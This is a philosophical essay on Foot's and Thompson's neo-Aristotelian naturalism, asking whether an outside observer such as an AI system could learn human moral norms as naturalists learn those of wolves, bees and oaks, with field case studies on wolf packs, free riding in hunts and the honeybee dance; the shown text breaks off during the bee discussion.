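# The field-naturalist analogy: could an outsider learn human norms as naturalists learn those of wolves, bees and oaks?

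## What the analogy claims

A naturalist who finds that an oak has shallow roots can call the tree defective, because oaks have deep, sturdy roots. The naturalist is not an oak and need not care whether oaks thrive. Some moral philosophers think that when we judge that a person is dishonest and that this is a fault in him, we make the same kind of judgement, comparing one human being with the way human beings live. If they are right, one can ask whether an artificial intelligence that had studied human beings from outside could judge the dishonest person as the naturalist judges the oak.

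The philosophers are chiefly Philippa Foot (1920–2010), who set out her view in *Natural Goodness* (2001), and Rosalind Hursthouse, whose version measures traits against four ends, including survival and the good functioning of the social group. Their position is called neo-Aristotelian naturalism. It is Aristotelian because it ties being good to living well as the kind of creature one is, and it is a naturalism because its standard comes from facts about a living species. According to Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, the central claim is that virtue is good in a human being in the way that deep roots are good in an oak, since each enables the organism to flourish.

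### "Good" and the noun after it

The oldest part of the argument is a distinction between two kinds of adjective, which Geach drew in his short 1956 article *Good and Evil*. He called adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "good" attributive. Two people can work out that something is a red car by pooling separate facts. You see from a distance that it is red, and a keener-sighted but colour-blind friend sees that it is a car. Nobody can work out that something is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car. "Big" is attributive too, so a big flea is not a big animal, because an attributive adjective takes its standard from the noun it goes with.

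It follows that good knives, good stomachs and good burglars need not share any one property. Geach's opponents at Oxford inferred that "good" does not mainly describe things, and that its constant function is to commend them. Geach replied with an example from arithmetic. Squaring 2 means doubling it and squaring 3 means trebling it, so no single multiplier works for every number, yet each number has a definite square. Likewise, he argued, once the noun is fixed, the standard for "good" is definite, whatever anyone's tastes.

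On this view, an outsider has to understand a thing to evaluate it, but doesn't have to care about it. Geach imagined a person who does not care at all about cricket but understands how the game works, and who can therefore say what a good batting wicket is (the wicket here is the strip of ground the batsman bats on). He also thought that someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't really know what "good hygrometer" means, and knows only how he might find out. In *Goodness*, Turp draws the general lesson that this kind of evaluation depends on first grasping the nature of the thing evaluated.

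It is unclear how far that carries over to people. Geach admitted that there is "much more difficulty" in getting from "man" to "good man" than with knives or wickets. He believed that philosophers could overcome this, but he did not attempt it in his article.

### Foot's thesis

Foot attempted this, though it took her several decades. She had come back to Oxford in 1945, just as news of the concentration camps arrived, and the leading moral philosophers then held that a moral judgement expresses an attitude. She thought that, on this view, telling a Nazi "we are right, and you are wrong" could have no substance. In an interview printed in *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve, 2009), she described where her alternative came from. Michael Thompson, then her graduate student in Los Angeles, had taken up the sentence "Humans have 32 teeth" from the work of Foot's friend Elizabeth Anscombe. Very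 few people have 32 teeth, so the sentence can't be about all humans or even most of them, and "some humans have 32 teeth" is too weak a claim. That leaves the question of what sort of truth the sentence expresses.

Thompson held that a statement such as "The wolf hunts in packs", the stock example, describes a life form, the way of living that a kind of organism shares. It is not a claim about how many wolves hunt that way. He called such statements natural-historical judgements, and Foot called them "Aristotelian categoricals". A true statement of this sort about what a kind of creature needs in its life also sets a standard, which Foot called a natural norm. An individual that falls short of the standard has a natural defect. Hursthouse (2012) retells Foot's favourite cases in *Philippa Ruth Foot*, a memoir of her friend. A wolf that eats what the others have caught but never joins the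 hunt is defective, and so is a chimpanzee that does not groom others. Human beings get on by making and keeping contracts and by helping each other when misfortune strikes, so a person who will do neither is also defective, and we call that defect a vice.

Foot argues that moral evaluation has the same structure as the evaluation of plants and animals. She asked Voorhoeve why anyone should distinguish the way a human being needs temperance from the way a deer needs swiftness, and she saw no reason to. Her chapter "Natural Norms" traces the standards for plants and animals to facts about the living things themselves, without appeal to the speaker's feelings, and the next chapter extends this pattern to human action.

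Lott (2018) explains in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* that Foot first meant to call her book *The Grammar of Goodness*, and that by "grammar" she meant the logical connections among a class of judgements. She held that the human good has the same structure as the good of plants and animals but differs from it, and she was not arguing that whatever matters to animals matters to us. Hursthouse adds that, on Foot's view, facts about how human life goes are natural facts, but the human sciences have no special authority over them. This is more awkward for an outside observer, because two judgements with the same logical form may have to be checked in different ways.

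### A count, a custom and a natural norm

People use "norm" both for what is usual and for what a group insists on. An observer who confused the two would badly misunderstand human beings.

A species' natural norms can differ from what is usual among its members. In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson (2007) invents a species of jellyfish, the umbrella jelly, and imagines a naturalist's monograph about it. According to the monograph, the mature jelly lays hundreds of eggs, and the egg develops into a polyp and then into a medusa, the adult swimming form. But the population has stayed roughly level for generations, so nearly all the eggs must have died early. The description is still true of the life form, even though almost no egg develops that way. A feature can also be nearly universal without setting a standard. Foot's example was the small patch of blue on a blue tit, which as far as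 she knew plays no part in the bird's life, whereas the peacock needs the colour in his tail to get a mate. She said a blue tit without its patch would be rare but not defective.

A social norm is a pattern of conduct that a group expects and enforces. Foot's old example was the rule of etiquette that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person. The rule applies to you whether or not you care about it, and people may think less of you for breaking it, but it would be hard to show that human beings need it as owls need night vision. A social norm can also be a natural norm. A group may punish people who break promises, for example, and on Foot's account promise-keeping is also part of how human beings manage their lives. But a group may also expect and enforce conduct that is a defect by the standard of the life form. Foot accepted variation between societies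 and did not claim that all moral norms are the same for everyone, though she thought that human beings quite generally need courage, temperance and wisdom.

The man's dishonesty resembles the oak's shallow roots only if truthfulness plays a part in the way human beings live. Counting how often people lie doesn't settle whether it does. Nor does observing what his neighbours do when they catch him lying, which shows their social norms. An AI system could know both of these things precisely and still not know whether truthfulness plays that part.

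### The argument in premises

The case for the outsider, meaning an inquirer that does not share the life form it studies, goes like this:

1. Naturalists know the natural norms of kinds to which they do not belong, such as wolves, bees and oaks.
2. Human moral norms are norms of the same sort, that is, natural norms of the human life form.
3. The method by which naturalists learn natural norms does not require the inquirer to belong to the kind under study.
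4. So an outsider, such as an AI system, could learn human moral norms by that method.

The last line is an inference from the premises and should not be attributed to Foot and Hursthouse, who were writing about human beings' judgements of one another. Premise 2 is theirs, but premise 3 is not. Nor does premise 3 follow from premise 1, since a method that works on every other species without the observer belonging to it might still fail on humans.

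Thompson gives premise 1 about as much support as it could have. In his story, an expert on jellyfish visits a distant reef and takes the first umbrella jelly she meets for a badly deformed specimen of a familiar species. When she finds that this reef and another are full of them, she concludes that the first one was sound, apart perhaps from a few broken tentacles. Thompson stresses that she reached all her judgements by observation, including those about defects. Defenders of Foot say similar things about real animals. In *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, Woodcock (2018) quotes Daniel Groll and Micah Lott, who insist that grasping a life form takes "actual fieldwork" and that we get our conception of the bobcat from observing bobcats. A critic of premise 1 can ask how often naturalists get such things wrong, and whether the ends against which they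 measure a trait come from the animals or from the naturalists.

Premise 2 has drawn the most criticism. Moosavi collects the objections that appeal to evolution. Elijah Millgram cites research suggesting that humans value dominant positions to a degree that no kind of justice could allow. Chrisoula Andreou points out that sociobiologists find plausible functions in survival and reproduction both for mothers' love and for mothers' killing of infants of the unwanted sex. If natural norms are whatever such research finds, they don't look much like moral norms. Some scholars dispute the research, but Moosavi thinks this hardly helps, because better research would be very unlikely to match our moral judgements either, and we don't wait for biologists to tell us whether justice is a virtue.

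According to Moosavi, Lott answers that human beings characteristically pursue their ends by practical reason, that is, by working out what there is good reason to do. To know what is naturally good in a human being, you therefore have to understand which actions reasons justify, and you learn that from a practically wise person rather than an evolutionary psychologist. This answer may well rescue premise 2, but it undermines premise 3. If the way to learn human norms is to become good at human practical reasoning, then watching the species is the wrong method, and the naturalist's success with oaks is no longer evidence about people. The objection that a rational animal's norms do not show in its behaviour can thus be used to deny premise 2, if one concludes that human norms are not natural norms at all, or premise 3, if one concludes that they are natural norms but can be known only by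 reasoning as humans do.

Moosavi thinks that questions about knowledge are a distraction. Her worry is whether norms of practical reason belong to the natural world at all, and she presents the critics' case as a dilemma. If natural goodness is tied to evolutionary function, it stops matching morality, but if it is adjusted until it matches, it is no longer clear what makes it natural. For an outsider, however, the whole issue is knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on virtue ethics, claims about human flourishing depend on scientific facts no less than claims about the flourishing of elephants do, but both depend on them only "in part". An outsider could presumably learn those scientific facts.

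The most direct attack on premise 3 comes from Thompson, who also gave the jellyfish example. In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, he agrees with Foot that considerations of justice belong to sound human reasoning, but he denies that this is something "we properly discover from a close study of human life". He thinks it has to come to us from inside, because treating such considerations as reasons is part of what makes our species what it is, and so part of what makes them reasons for us. If he is right, the method that works for jellyfish fails for humans. The objection that only a human could say what counts as characteristic human enjoyment, or as a human group in good working order, would count against the same premise.

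I would not, as it were, send the outsider home yet.

 

Thompson says that Foot can argue from appearances against the suggestion that human beings reason only about how to get what they already want. People call choices reasonable or unreasonable whatever the chooser's aims, and they give advice without first studying those aims closely. An outsider could record all of this but would lack the insider's confidence that the judgements are correct. Thompson holds that even the insider's confidence must, at a certain level, be groundless, so insiders do not seem to have evidence that the outsider lacks. They do have a standpoint, and premise 3 depends mainly on whether one needs that standpoint to know the norm or only to live by it.

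The premise also has a gap concerning the observer, since every naturalist so far has been a living, reasoning animal. Thompson compares the naturalist to a linguist who learns a foreign language by studying its speakers, until she can say what they are telling each other and sometimes whether it is true. The linguist does not belong to their community, but she already speaks a language. The success of human naturalists shows that an observer need not belong to the species she studies, but it leaves open how much she relies on being alive or on having reasons of her own.

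### Whom a norm binds, and who can know it

Woodcock raises a different question about outsiders. He complains that Foot's theory provides norms only for human beings, and so offers Martians, elves or Wookiees no guidance about justice and honesty, even if they reason much as we do. A defender of Foot might reply that the same norms bind every creature with practical reason. Woodcock thinks this reply gives up Foot's theory, because the human species then plays no part in it and what remains is Kant's ethics. The better reply, he says, is that each species has its own norms of practical reason, and that these are likely to overlap a good deal among species with similar lives.

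If the better reply is correct, human honesty as such does not bind a Martian. That leaves open whether the Martian can know what human honesty requires, since a naturalist can learn about oaks without having a duty to put down roots. Woodcock is asking who falls under human norms, while the argument set out in premises concerns who can find out what those norms are.

In the 1970s Foot held that a person could recognise the requirements of morality, as one recognises those of etiquette, and have no reason to act on them. She later came to think that someone who sees no reason to be just has a defect of practical reason. But she meant a defect in a human being, so her later view still allows that an outsider could recognise the requirements of morality and have no reason to act on them. Geach's account allows this too. He held that calling something "a good A" guides your choice only if you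 want an A, and that "good human act" is special because no human being can avoid choosing how to act. An AI system may also have to choose how to act, but it is not choosing how to be a human being. It could know human norms without being moved by them, as the man bored by cricket knows about wickets.

Lott's view would complicate this separation. According to Moosavi, Lott thinks that we come to know some aspects of the human life form by acquiring virtue, and a virtuous person acts on the reasons for honesty rather than just listing them. If those aspects can be known only in this way, an outsider that stayed indifferent to such reasons would not fully understand the human life form.

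## From observing wolves, bees and oaks to a standard for them

Nobody thinks you have to acquire a wolf's virtues to find out how wolves live. With wolves, bees and oaks, the worry about an observer who is indifferent to the reasons of the creature it studies doesn't come up, so one can look at the naturalist's method by itself. Take the wolf that eats from the kill and never joins the hunt. To conclude that it is defective, a naturalist has to do roughly the following:

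1. Pick out the kind: these animals are wolves.
2. Observe its members: follow several packs and record what they eat, how they get it and how they raise their young.
3. Separate what matters in a wolf's life from what doesn't: getting food matters, and a pale mark on the muzzle probably doesn't.
4. State natural-historical judgements: "The wolf hunts in packs."
5. Say what the trait does in that life: by hunting together, wolves bring down prey that one wolf could not.
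6. Derive the norm: a wolf needs to take part in the hunt.
7. Judge an individual: this wolf takes no part, so it is defective in that respect.

This procedure draws on Foot and Thompson, though neither sets it out in seven steps. Field studies complicate the claim about pack hunting, but the usual version is good enough to illustrate the reasoning. A naturalist wouldn't follow the steps strictly in order, because it is hard to tell that hunting matters to wolves before you have some idea of what it does for them.

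### Picking out the kind

You can't count wolves until you have decided which animals are wolves. Thompson (1995) goes further in *The Representation of Life*, claiming that you can't even describe what a single organism is doing without some idea of its kind. Groll and Lott illustrate this with cell division in *Is there a role for ‘human nature’ in debates about human enhancement?* An amoeba reproduces when it divides, but when a cell in a human body divides, the human being is only maintaining itself. The chemistry may be much the same in both, so you have to know what kind of creature you are looking at to say which process is going on.

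Thompson takes an extreme case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by accident produces a thing physically identical to him. Its genes can't settle whether the limbs at its sides are arms or mutilated wings, because the genes might be defective too. Thompson concludes that the thing is not even alive, which many readers will find hard to believe. But one can reject that conclusion and still accept that describing something as an "arm" or a "mutilated wing" presupposes a kind.

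Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, ask why an animal has to be judged as a specimen of its species. It also has a particular genotype and belongs to a herd, a local population and a genus, and it could be judged as a specimen of any of these. Foot said that "life form" might be a better term than "species", but Copp and Sobel find it unclear what a life form is if it isn't a species.

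Thompson partly answers this. When you describe an animal as eating or breeding, you are already relying on an idea of its life form, so you don't choose the life form afterwards from a list of classifications. This rules out the herd, since belonging to one doesn't determine whether a dividing cell is reproducing. He also thinks it is an accident of evolution that life forms fall into larger groups, such as genera, at all. His answer is weaker against a local population that lives differently from the rest of its species, and he admits that his bare notion of a life form leaves open many questions about which life forms are the same and which are different. A biologist's definition, based on interbreeding, might settle some of them. According to *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot's Ethical Naturalism*, Foot and Thompson meant the everyday concept of a species, not the specialised one of evolutionary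 theory. The everyday concept is enough to tell a wolf from an oak, but it may not be enough at the boundary between two closely related kinds.

### What "the bobcat breeds in spring" means

Thompson explains the judgements themselves by comparing them to the voice-over in a nature documentary. The film shows one mother bobcat with three cubs, while the narrator says that the female bobcat gives birth to two to four. If the cubs die of distemper before the summer scenes, the film-maker can continue with another family without deceiving anyone, because the film is about bobcats in general and is not a biography of one family. A field guide entry such as "Nocturnal. Eats worms and fish" likewise describes a species, although it has the same clipped style as a wanted poster for one man.

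Such a judgement has no quantifier (a word such as "all", "most" or "some") to show how many individuals it covers. Thompson argues that adding one always changes the meaning, as it would in the sentence about 32 teeth. The mayfly breeds shortly before dying, but most mayflies die long before they breed, and Groll and Lott say that only a few out of thousands reach adulthood. In Woodcock's retelling of another example, the statement "An umbrella jellyfish has 140 tentacles" can be true even if the average number in the population has never been exactly 140.

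The judgements also combine in a way that statistics don't. If the bobcat breeds in spring and the bobcat nurses its young, then the bobcat does both. But if most of a population have one feature and most have another, it doesn't follow that most have both. If 60 per cent have each feature, as few as 20 per cent may have both. Thompson notes that joining enough true judgements this way would presumably produce a true description that fits no bobcat that has ever lived. This is less surprising if you consider a species with a hundred independent features, each present in 95 per cent of its members. Only about 0.6 per cent of them would have all hundred.

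Thompson argues that we can't explain the sentence by adding a silent "if nothing interferes", because we already need to know about bobcats to say what interferes with them. Newborn cubs die if their mother leaves them alone and grow if she nurses them. Nobody thinks her nursing interferes with how the cubs would develop by themselves, but only because we know how bobcats raise their young. Adding "in normal conditions" fails for a related reason. Water is a liquid in normal conditions, but "normal" there means room temperature, which is normal for us rather than for water. By contrast, if bobcats breed only above a certain altitude, that condition is itself a fact about bobcats.

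The suggestion closest to ethics is that the judgement is about how things ought to be. The logician Gottlob Frege proposed that "The horse is a four-legged animal" might mean that all properly constituted horses have four legs. If that means horses that are as they should be in every respect, there are probably none, and the sentence would then be true with any number of legs. A bare "ought" doesn't work either, since someone in a certain mood would agree that every cockroach ought to be killed. The "ought" has to concern what a horse should be as a horse, and this brings back the kind, which the analysis was supposed to explain. Thompson therefore reverses the order. He starts with the description of the kind and derives the standard from it by a rule he calls simple-minded: if the S is F, and this S is not F, then this S is defective in not being F.

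He compares this with a rule for oddness, by which an individual is odd if it lacks what most of the others have. In a judgment of oddness, the others have "not much, really" to do with the individual, but he thinks they have "everything" to do with it in a judgment of defect, because you already relied on the life form when you described the individual.

### From what a trait does to a norm

If you apply Thompson's rule to everything in a field guide, too many things count as defects. A blue tit without its patch would be defective, whereas Foot thought it merely rare. Moosavi explains that Foot adds a teleological condition, one about what things are for. A judgement can be grounds for calling an individual defective only if it concerns something that "plays a part" in the characteristic life of the kind. The peacock's tail meets this condition, but the blue tit's patch does not.

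Land (2019), in a doctoral dissertation on Foot, notes that Foot's whole account relies on this idea of a function and that it isn't immediately clear how Foot understood it. Thompson offers one way to understand it. If someone dissecting a live frog asks why the heart contracts, the answer is that its beating circulates the blood. The same answer would apply to another frog, because the question is about frogs in general. Thompson says such answers show how the parts of a life depend on one another. They are not hypotheses about past natural selection or claims about anyone's plans. Even if God had created a furry animal in order to have plenty of pink fur along a river, that would not be what the fur does in the animal's life. This explains what kind of claim we make when we say something has a function, but leaves open which ends a function has to serve.

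For plants and animals, Foot takes those ends to be, roughly, self-maintenance and reproduction. She starts with how a species achieves them, then works out what its members need to achieve them that way. She treats that need as the norm and applies it to individuals.

An oak is tall and heavy, and it can't live sprawled along the ground as a creeping plant does. It needs deep, sturdy roots to stay upright in wind for a very long time. An oak with shallow, spindly roots is defective even if no storm ever comes. This norm depends on the oak's way of life and wouldn't suit every plant, since a reed, for example, should be pliable.

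A honeybee that finds nectar returns to the hive and dances, which lets other bees know where the nectar is. The colony depends on what its foragers collect, so a forager that has found nectar needs to dance. One that doesn't is defective, although it may have fed well itself. Levy (2009) stresses that there is something wrong with both this bee and the free-riding wolf even if they don't suffer from what they lack. So on Foot's account, "a good wolf" doesn't mean a wolf that is doing well for itself.

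The wolf that shares the kill without hunting is defective because wolves get their food by hunting together and it leaves that work to the others. It may still be doing very well, since it gets the meat and avoids the hooves. A wolf in a zoo never hunts either, but it may have everything it needs for hunting except the chance. Lott distinguishes having a well-formed capacity from exercising it, and this seems to be the difference between the two animals. Lott thinks the zoo wolf is worse off for not hunting, but that is a fact about its situation and need not be a defect in the wolf. An observer who recorded only whether each wolf hunted couldn't tell the two apart. To judge them correctly, the observer would also have to know whether each had the chance to hunt.

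### What the observer sees and what the observer brings

Groll and Lott address a puzzle in a long note. If you need an idea of the life form before you can describe an animal as eating or breeding, and you can learn about the life form only by watching animals eat and breed, how does anyone get started? They respond by separating two claims. They accept that a naturalist's final conception of a life form comes after observation and rests on it, which is why they insist on fieldwork. But they deny that the naturalist ever observed the animals with no idea of a life form at all.

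They borrow Thompson's jellyfish example to show how little the first idea needs to contain. The visitor seeing her first umbrella jelly has no concept of that species yet, but she already thinks of the animal as belonging to "this kind of jelly", whatever kind that is. Without that thought, she couldn't suppose that the tentacles are parts of it rather than parasites or tumours. Her first idea of the kind may be quite wrong, and further observation can correct it.

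On Thompson's view, the observer contributes a form of judgement that contains no information about jellyfish. Woodcock thinks the observer contributes much more. On his account of Foot's position, "we author the content of natural norms", although observation continues to test and revise that content. If that were right, two observers with identical records might author different norms for wolves, and it is hard to see what would make either mistaken.

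This fits badly with what Thompson says. He allows that someone's understanding of a life form may be "largely mistaken", which would make little sense if the understanding created its own object. He also contrasts living things with techniques such as baking bread. A technique that nobody has thought of is only a possible technique, whereas life forms that nobody has recognised are common. An observer may have to supply the kind of sentence used to describe the jellyfish, but whether the sentence is true depends on the jellyfish. This is encouraging for an outsider, because it means there are facts about the life form to discover.

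Thompson's view requires an outsider to be able to make natural-historical judgements as well as count frequencies. Groll and Lott imagine a disease that leaves every living tiger with three legs. An observer that could think only in frequencies would report that tigers have three legs, and observing more tigers would make it more confident. An observer that could make natural-historical judgements would report that every tiger is missing a leg, and it wouldn't have to be a tiger to do so. Thompson thinks that part of knowing how to use a word like "bobcat" is being able to make this sort of judgement with it. By that standard, an AI system that distinguished the two kinds of report, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones, would have much of what he requires. He also thinks that an intellect without this capacity could not experience things as alive, but an AI system's skill with sentences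 about tigers wouldn't settle whether it experiences anything.

Groll and Lott require evidence, so somebody must have watched bobcats, though not necessarily the one making the judgement. An AI system that learned about bobcats from field guides would rely on other people's fieldwork and inherit their mistakes.

A naturalist can do plenty of fieldwork and still be unsure what to count as a defect. Groll and Lott mention the birds of Chernobyl, which have smaller brains than birds that escaped the radiation. They say the birds are stunted, and would be stunted even if the radiation covered the whole earth. They also imagine that 90 per cent of adult humans have a heart defect that makes them take a nap at three every afternoon. They say the nap isn't part of the human life form, however common it is, because it results from a defect.

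That seems right, but they have told us that it is a defect, and a visitor who found nearly everybody asleep at three would have to discover this. In Chernobyl, researchers could compare the birds with healthy ones elsewhere, but worldwide fallout would rule out such a comparison. The visitor would instead have to learn what hearts do in a human body and find that most of these hearts did it badly. So an observer needs to know about functions both to work out which common things belong in the natural history and to draw norms from it.

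### Fighting elk and unusual snails

Every autumn bull elk fight over females, and they often hurt and sometimes kill each other. Since it is easy to imagine a safer way for elk to breed, one might still doubt that what is characteristic of a kind is good. Lott replies that what counts as an injury to an elk depends on what elk do, because an injury is whatever damages an elk's capacities or stops him from using them. So anyone who says that elk would be better off without the fights is relying on the elk's characteristic life to define "better off".

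The reply shows that we need to refer to the characteristic life of elk to say what harms one. But Lott also says that the fighting itself, as distinct from the wounds, is good for the bull. This follows if an elk's good simply is that characteristic life, which is how Lott understands Foot. A critic who questions the step from "characteristic" to "good" is unlikely to accept that definition.

Copp and Sobel examine this step by considering animals that depart from what is characteristic and seem none the worse for it. They think Foot and Hursthouse come dangerously close to treating difference as defect. A snail protects itself by withdrawing into its shell until the predator loses interest, so a fragile shell is a defect but slowness isn't. Suppose one snail had a much stronger shell than all the others, but no heavier or more cumbersome. Copp and Sobel say this would be a wonderful shell,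 and that a somewhat quicker snail that could outrun one of its predators wouldn't be defective either. They conclude that a shell's goodness depends on how well it achieves the purpose of a snail's shell, not on what the textbooks call characteristic.

Foot can accept this conclusion about the shell. On her account a trait sets a standard only through the part it plays, and the shell's part is to keep predators out, so the norm is that a snail's shell should be strong enough to do that. A shell that is stronger than necessary also meets the norm. The miracle in the example matters too, because an ordinary snail would have to carry the extra weight, and past some point a thicker shell would presumably be a handicap. Copp and Sobel have shown that "characteristic" is a loose word for the standard, and that anyone who reads it as "typical" will go wrong. An outsider that searched a population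 of snails for outliers would pick out the strongest shell along with the weakest, and it would need to know what shells are for to tell which snail was worse off.

The quick snail is a bigger problem for Thompson's rule than for Foot. "The snail is slow" is a sentence one would expect in a field guide, so under Thompson's rule a snail that isn't slow is defective. Foot's condition avoids this result because slowness doesn't benefit a snail; the shell only lets it survive being slow. Like the blue tit's patch, slowness is true of the kind but sets no standard for its members.

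The best reply to Copp and Sobel, then, is that a defect is a failure to do what the kind needs done, and neither of their snails fails at anything. This reply is harder to defend if the quick snail also has a thin shell and survives better than its neighbours by running away. A defender could say that the snail's shell is defective and that it has made up for this with speed. Levy points out that Foot evaluates a feature by its general role, not by how a particular case turns out, so a slow deer is defective even on a day when a swift one runs into a trap. This is believable for a single snail, but less so if its descendants inherit both traits and the whole population comes to survive by running away.

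Woodcock raises this difficulty with real animals. A meerkat with a louder alarm call would be better at something meerkats already do, so Foot's supporters can easily call that an improvement, but the first vervet monkey to give a special call for eagles was doing something new. Groll and Lott hold that a living thing benefits from whatever helps it to live well as the kind of thing it is, which fits the meerkat better than the vervet. Woodcock grants that Foot's supporters can revise the natural history when a kind changes. The same unusually small wings look like a defect in an emu if we think of emus as birds that fly, and sensible if we think of them as flightless. A naturalist who arrived during the change would have to decide which description to use, and neither Thompson's rule nor Foot's condition determines when to switch.

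## How naturalists find and correct their mistakes

A naturalist who follows every rule for deriving a norm from a description can still misjudge an animal if the description is wrong. Many biologists misdescribed wolf packs for about fifty years, and biologists argued for decades over what bees do with their dance. The people who settled these questions were outsiders to the species they studied, so their methods are a fair guide to what an outsider could do to learn human norms.

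### Wolves that could not leave

Rudolf Schenkel, a Swiss zoologist, began watching the wolves at Basel Zoo in 1934. He reported in *Expression Studies on Wolves* (1947) that up to ten of them lived together on a floor of about 10 by 20 metres. He saw wolves compete for rank within their own sex. The top-ranked male and female, the "alpha" animals, kept their places by constantly suppressing their rivals. High-ranking wolves sometimes joined in attacking the weakest one, and a few of these attacks were fatal.

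Schenkel knew that captivity might be distorting what he saw. To find out which behaviour was natural to wolves, he also observed wolves at Zurich Zoo, as well as dingos, jackals, foxes and domestic dogs. But all of these animals were captive or domesticated, so comparing them couldn't tell him how wild wolves live. He knew of no thorough study of wild packs and relied partly on animal novels, including Jack London's. He supposed that wolves assembled into packs each winter, but mentioned in a footnote that a pack might instead be a pair of wolves with their yearling or two-year-old offspring.

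The footnote was closer to the truth. L. David Mech, an American biologist who had earlier accepted the usual picture, spent thirteen summers with a wild pack on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic. People had rarely hunted wolves there, and he got the pack so used to him that he could watch from as close as a metre. He and an assistant noted each time one wolf submitted to another by its posture, but he saw no contests for dominance in those thirteen summers. In *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs* (1999), Mech drew on these records and earlier fieldwork to conclude that a typical pack is a family of a breeding pair and their young from the last one to three years. Most of the young leave by the age of two, look for a mate and start packs of their own.

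Wild wolves do have ranks. In the summers of 1990 and 1991, Mech counted 80 submissions in the pack, 61 of them to the breeding male and 18 to the breeding female. But who submitted to whom was a poor guide to who got the food. When Mech threw the male a hare of about 5 kilograms, the female snatched it out of his mouth and he didn't try to get it back. Mech threw another, and the male ate the head and carried the rest half a kilometre to her. Mech thinks that calling such a wolf an "alpha" adds nothing to calling it a parent.

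A naturalist who knew only the Basel wolves might have written "The wolf fights for rank", and under Thompson's rule a wolf that never competed would then be defective. Some researchers tried to pick out future leaders in litters of captive pups by temperament. Mech replied that he knew of no wolf that had left its pack for good, lived long enough and still failed to breed. In the wild, a low-ranking two-year-old is usually a young animal that hasn't left its pack yet.

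Schenkel probably described his wolves accurately, but he mistook their behavior when confined together for the way wolves live. Mech suspects that most species would form ranks if people confined them together like this, and he compares the method to studying human families in refugee camps.

Mech's own evidence has limits. He watched one pack, and only in summer, but wolves mate in winter. A few large packs contain several breeding females, and another field biologist, Gordon Haber, had reported intense rivalry in one of them. A year later, in *Leadership in wolf, Canis lupus, packs*, Mech (2000) still wanted quantitative data on who leads such packs.

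He also had to interpret what he saw. In 1994 he sometimes saw a mother pin her two-year-old daughter hard to the ground. He admits that another observer might have called this hostile, but to him it looked like a mother with a pup she couldn't control. An outsider that knew nothing of parents and children might not have thought of that explanation. But Schenkel had warned that sympathy interferes with careful observation, and that our words for the behaviour of higher mammals come from human society. The main point doesn't depend on anyone's intuition about wolves, though, since an observer can check who a pack member's parents are and when it leaves.

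### When a wolf hangs back

Wild packs hunt together, but not every member necessarily does its share. MacNulty, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk*, used records of 469 encounters between wolves and elk in Yellowstone National Park. They could recognise 94 wolves individually, and noted whether each wolf took part in attacking the elk, singling one out and seizing it.

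In Yellowstone, adding wolves to a hunting group improved its success only up to about four wolves, although people had commonly assumed that bigger groups catch more. Below that number, each extra wolf raised the odds of success at each stage of the hunt by a little under half, and above it extra wolves made no measurable difference. Individual wolves also began to do less at about the same point. In groups larger than four, each additional companion lowered the odds that a given wolf would help seize an elk by about a third, but lowered the odds that it would join the initial attack by only about an eighth. Seizing an elk is the most dangerous part of the hunt, because elk kick, trample and use their antlers.

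MacNulty and colleagues concluded that the wolves were free riding, staying close enough to eat while others took the risks. They also tested other explanations. If clumsy companions were getting in the way, success should have suffered most in groups of poor hunters. It didn't, and larger groups took no longer to complete a successful hunt. If wolves were taking turns, one that had already attacked that day should have been less likely to attack again. It was more likely to, although the data on this were thin. Wolves with pups to feed held back less than wolves without them.

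I find the evidence for free riding fairly persuasive, but some of it is weaker than the summary suggests. For the final stage, a model in which group size made no difference to the group's success fitted almost as well as the best one. The observers also had to infer from a wolf's behaviour that it was withholding effort.

The effect of group size also depends on the prey. In *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison*, MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues (2014) applied the same method to 239 encounters with bison, which are much harder to kill than elk. They estimated that a lone wolf captured an elk about 14 per cent of the time and a bison about 1 per cent of the time. With bison, capture success kept rising until the group had about eleven wolves. They think that wolves cooperate more when one hunter has little chance alone. That explanation is reasonable, but this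 time they measured only the group's success, not each wolf's contribution. Many of the bison they counted as captured also got away afterwards.

Free riding could be a defect even though it is common among wolves, just as three legs wouldn't be normal for a tiger even if a disease left every tiger with three. But wolves hold back in a pattern that depends on the danger, the size of the group and whether they have pups, which suggests that free riding isn't always a defect. It would be odd for a damaged instinct to fail mainly when others were already doing the work. A more accurate natural history might therefore read: "The wolf joins the hunt when its help makes a difference, and often hangs back when it doesn't." By that standard, a fifth wolf that watches four others bring down an elk isn't defective. A wolf that never joins in, even when it has one companion and hungry pups, still would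 be. Foot's example holds because her wolf never joins in, but a naturalist would have to watch for more than one afternoon to recognise such a wolf.

This defence may be too generous. People also tend to slack off in larger groups, and we don't usually excuse it just because it follows a pattern. If MacNulty and colleagues are right that holding back is why large groups do no better than small ones, it means the pack catches fewer elk. But holding back also spares wolves some injuries, and a badly injured wolf can't join later hunts. The Yellowstone researchers didn't weigh these effects against each other.

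A wolf that seems idle may also be useful. According to *Beneficial laggards* (2010), the success of some group hunts by lions, wild dogs and chimpanzees depends more on having enough animals in place to cut off the prey's escape than on how hard each one works. The Yellowstone observers would have scored a wolf that stood in an elk's way as not attacking. MacNulty also told Explore Big Sky, a Montana news outlet, that bigger packs are better at holding territory, so a wolf that adds little to a hunt may still help defend the pack's land. "The wolf hunts in packs" can be true even if hunting doesn't explain the size of the packs.

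### What bees do with the dance

When a honeybee returns from a good source of food, she runs in a straight line on the vertical comb while waggling her body, then circles back and repeats the run. *Neuroethology of the Waggle Dance* (2019) explains that the angle between her run and straight up matches the angle between the directions of the food and the sun, and that a longer run means a greater distance. The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out this code and concluded that the bees crowding round the dancer use it to fly to the food.

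The code in the dance doesn't by itself prove that other bees read it. A hunter can tell from a deer's tracks where it went, but that doesn't mean other deer read the tracks. In the late 1960s the American biologist Adrian Wenner and his colleagues raised this kind of objection, arguing that the recruits, the bees that leave the hive after following a dance, were searching for the scent the dancer had brought home. When they put out scented stations that no dancer had visited, recruits turned up there too.

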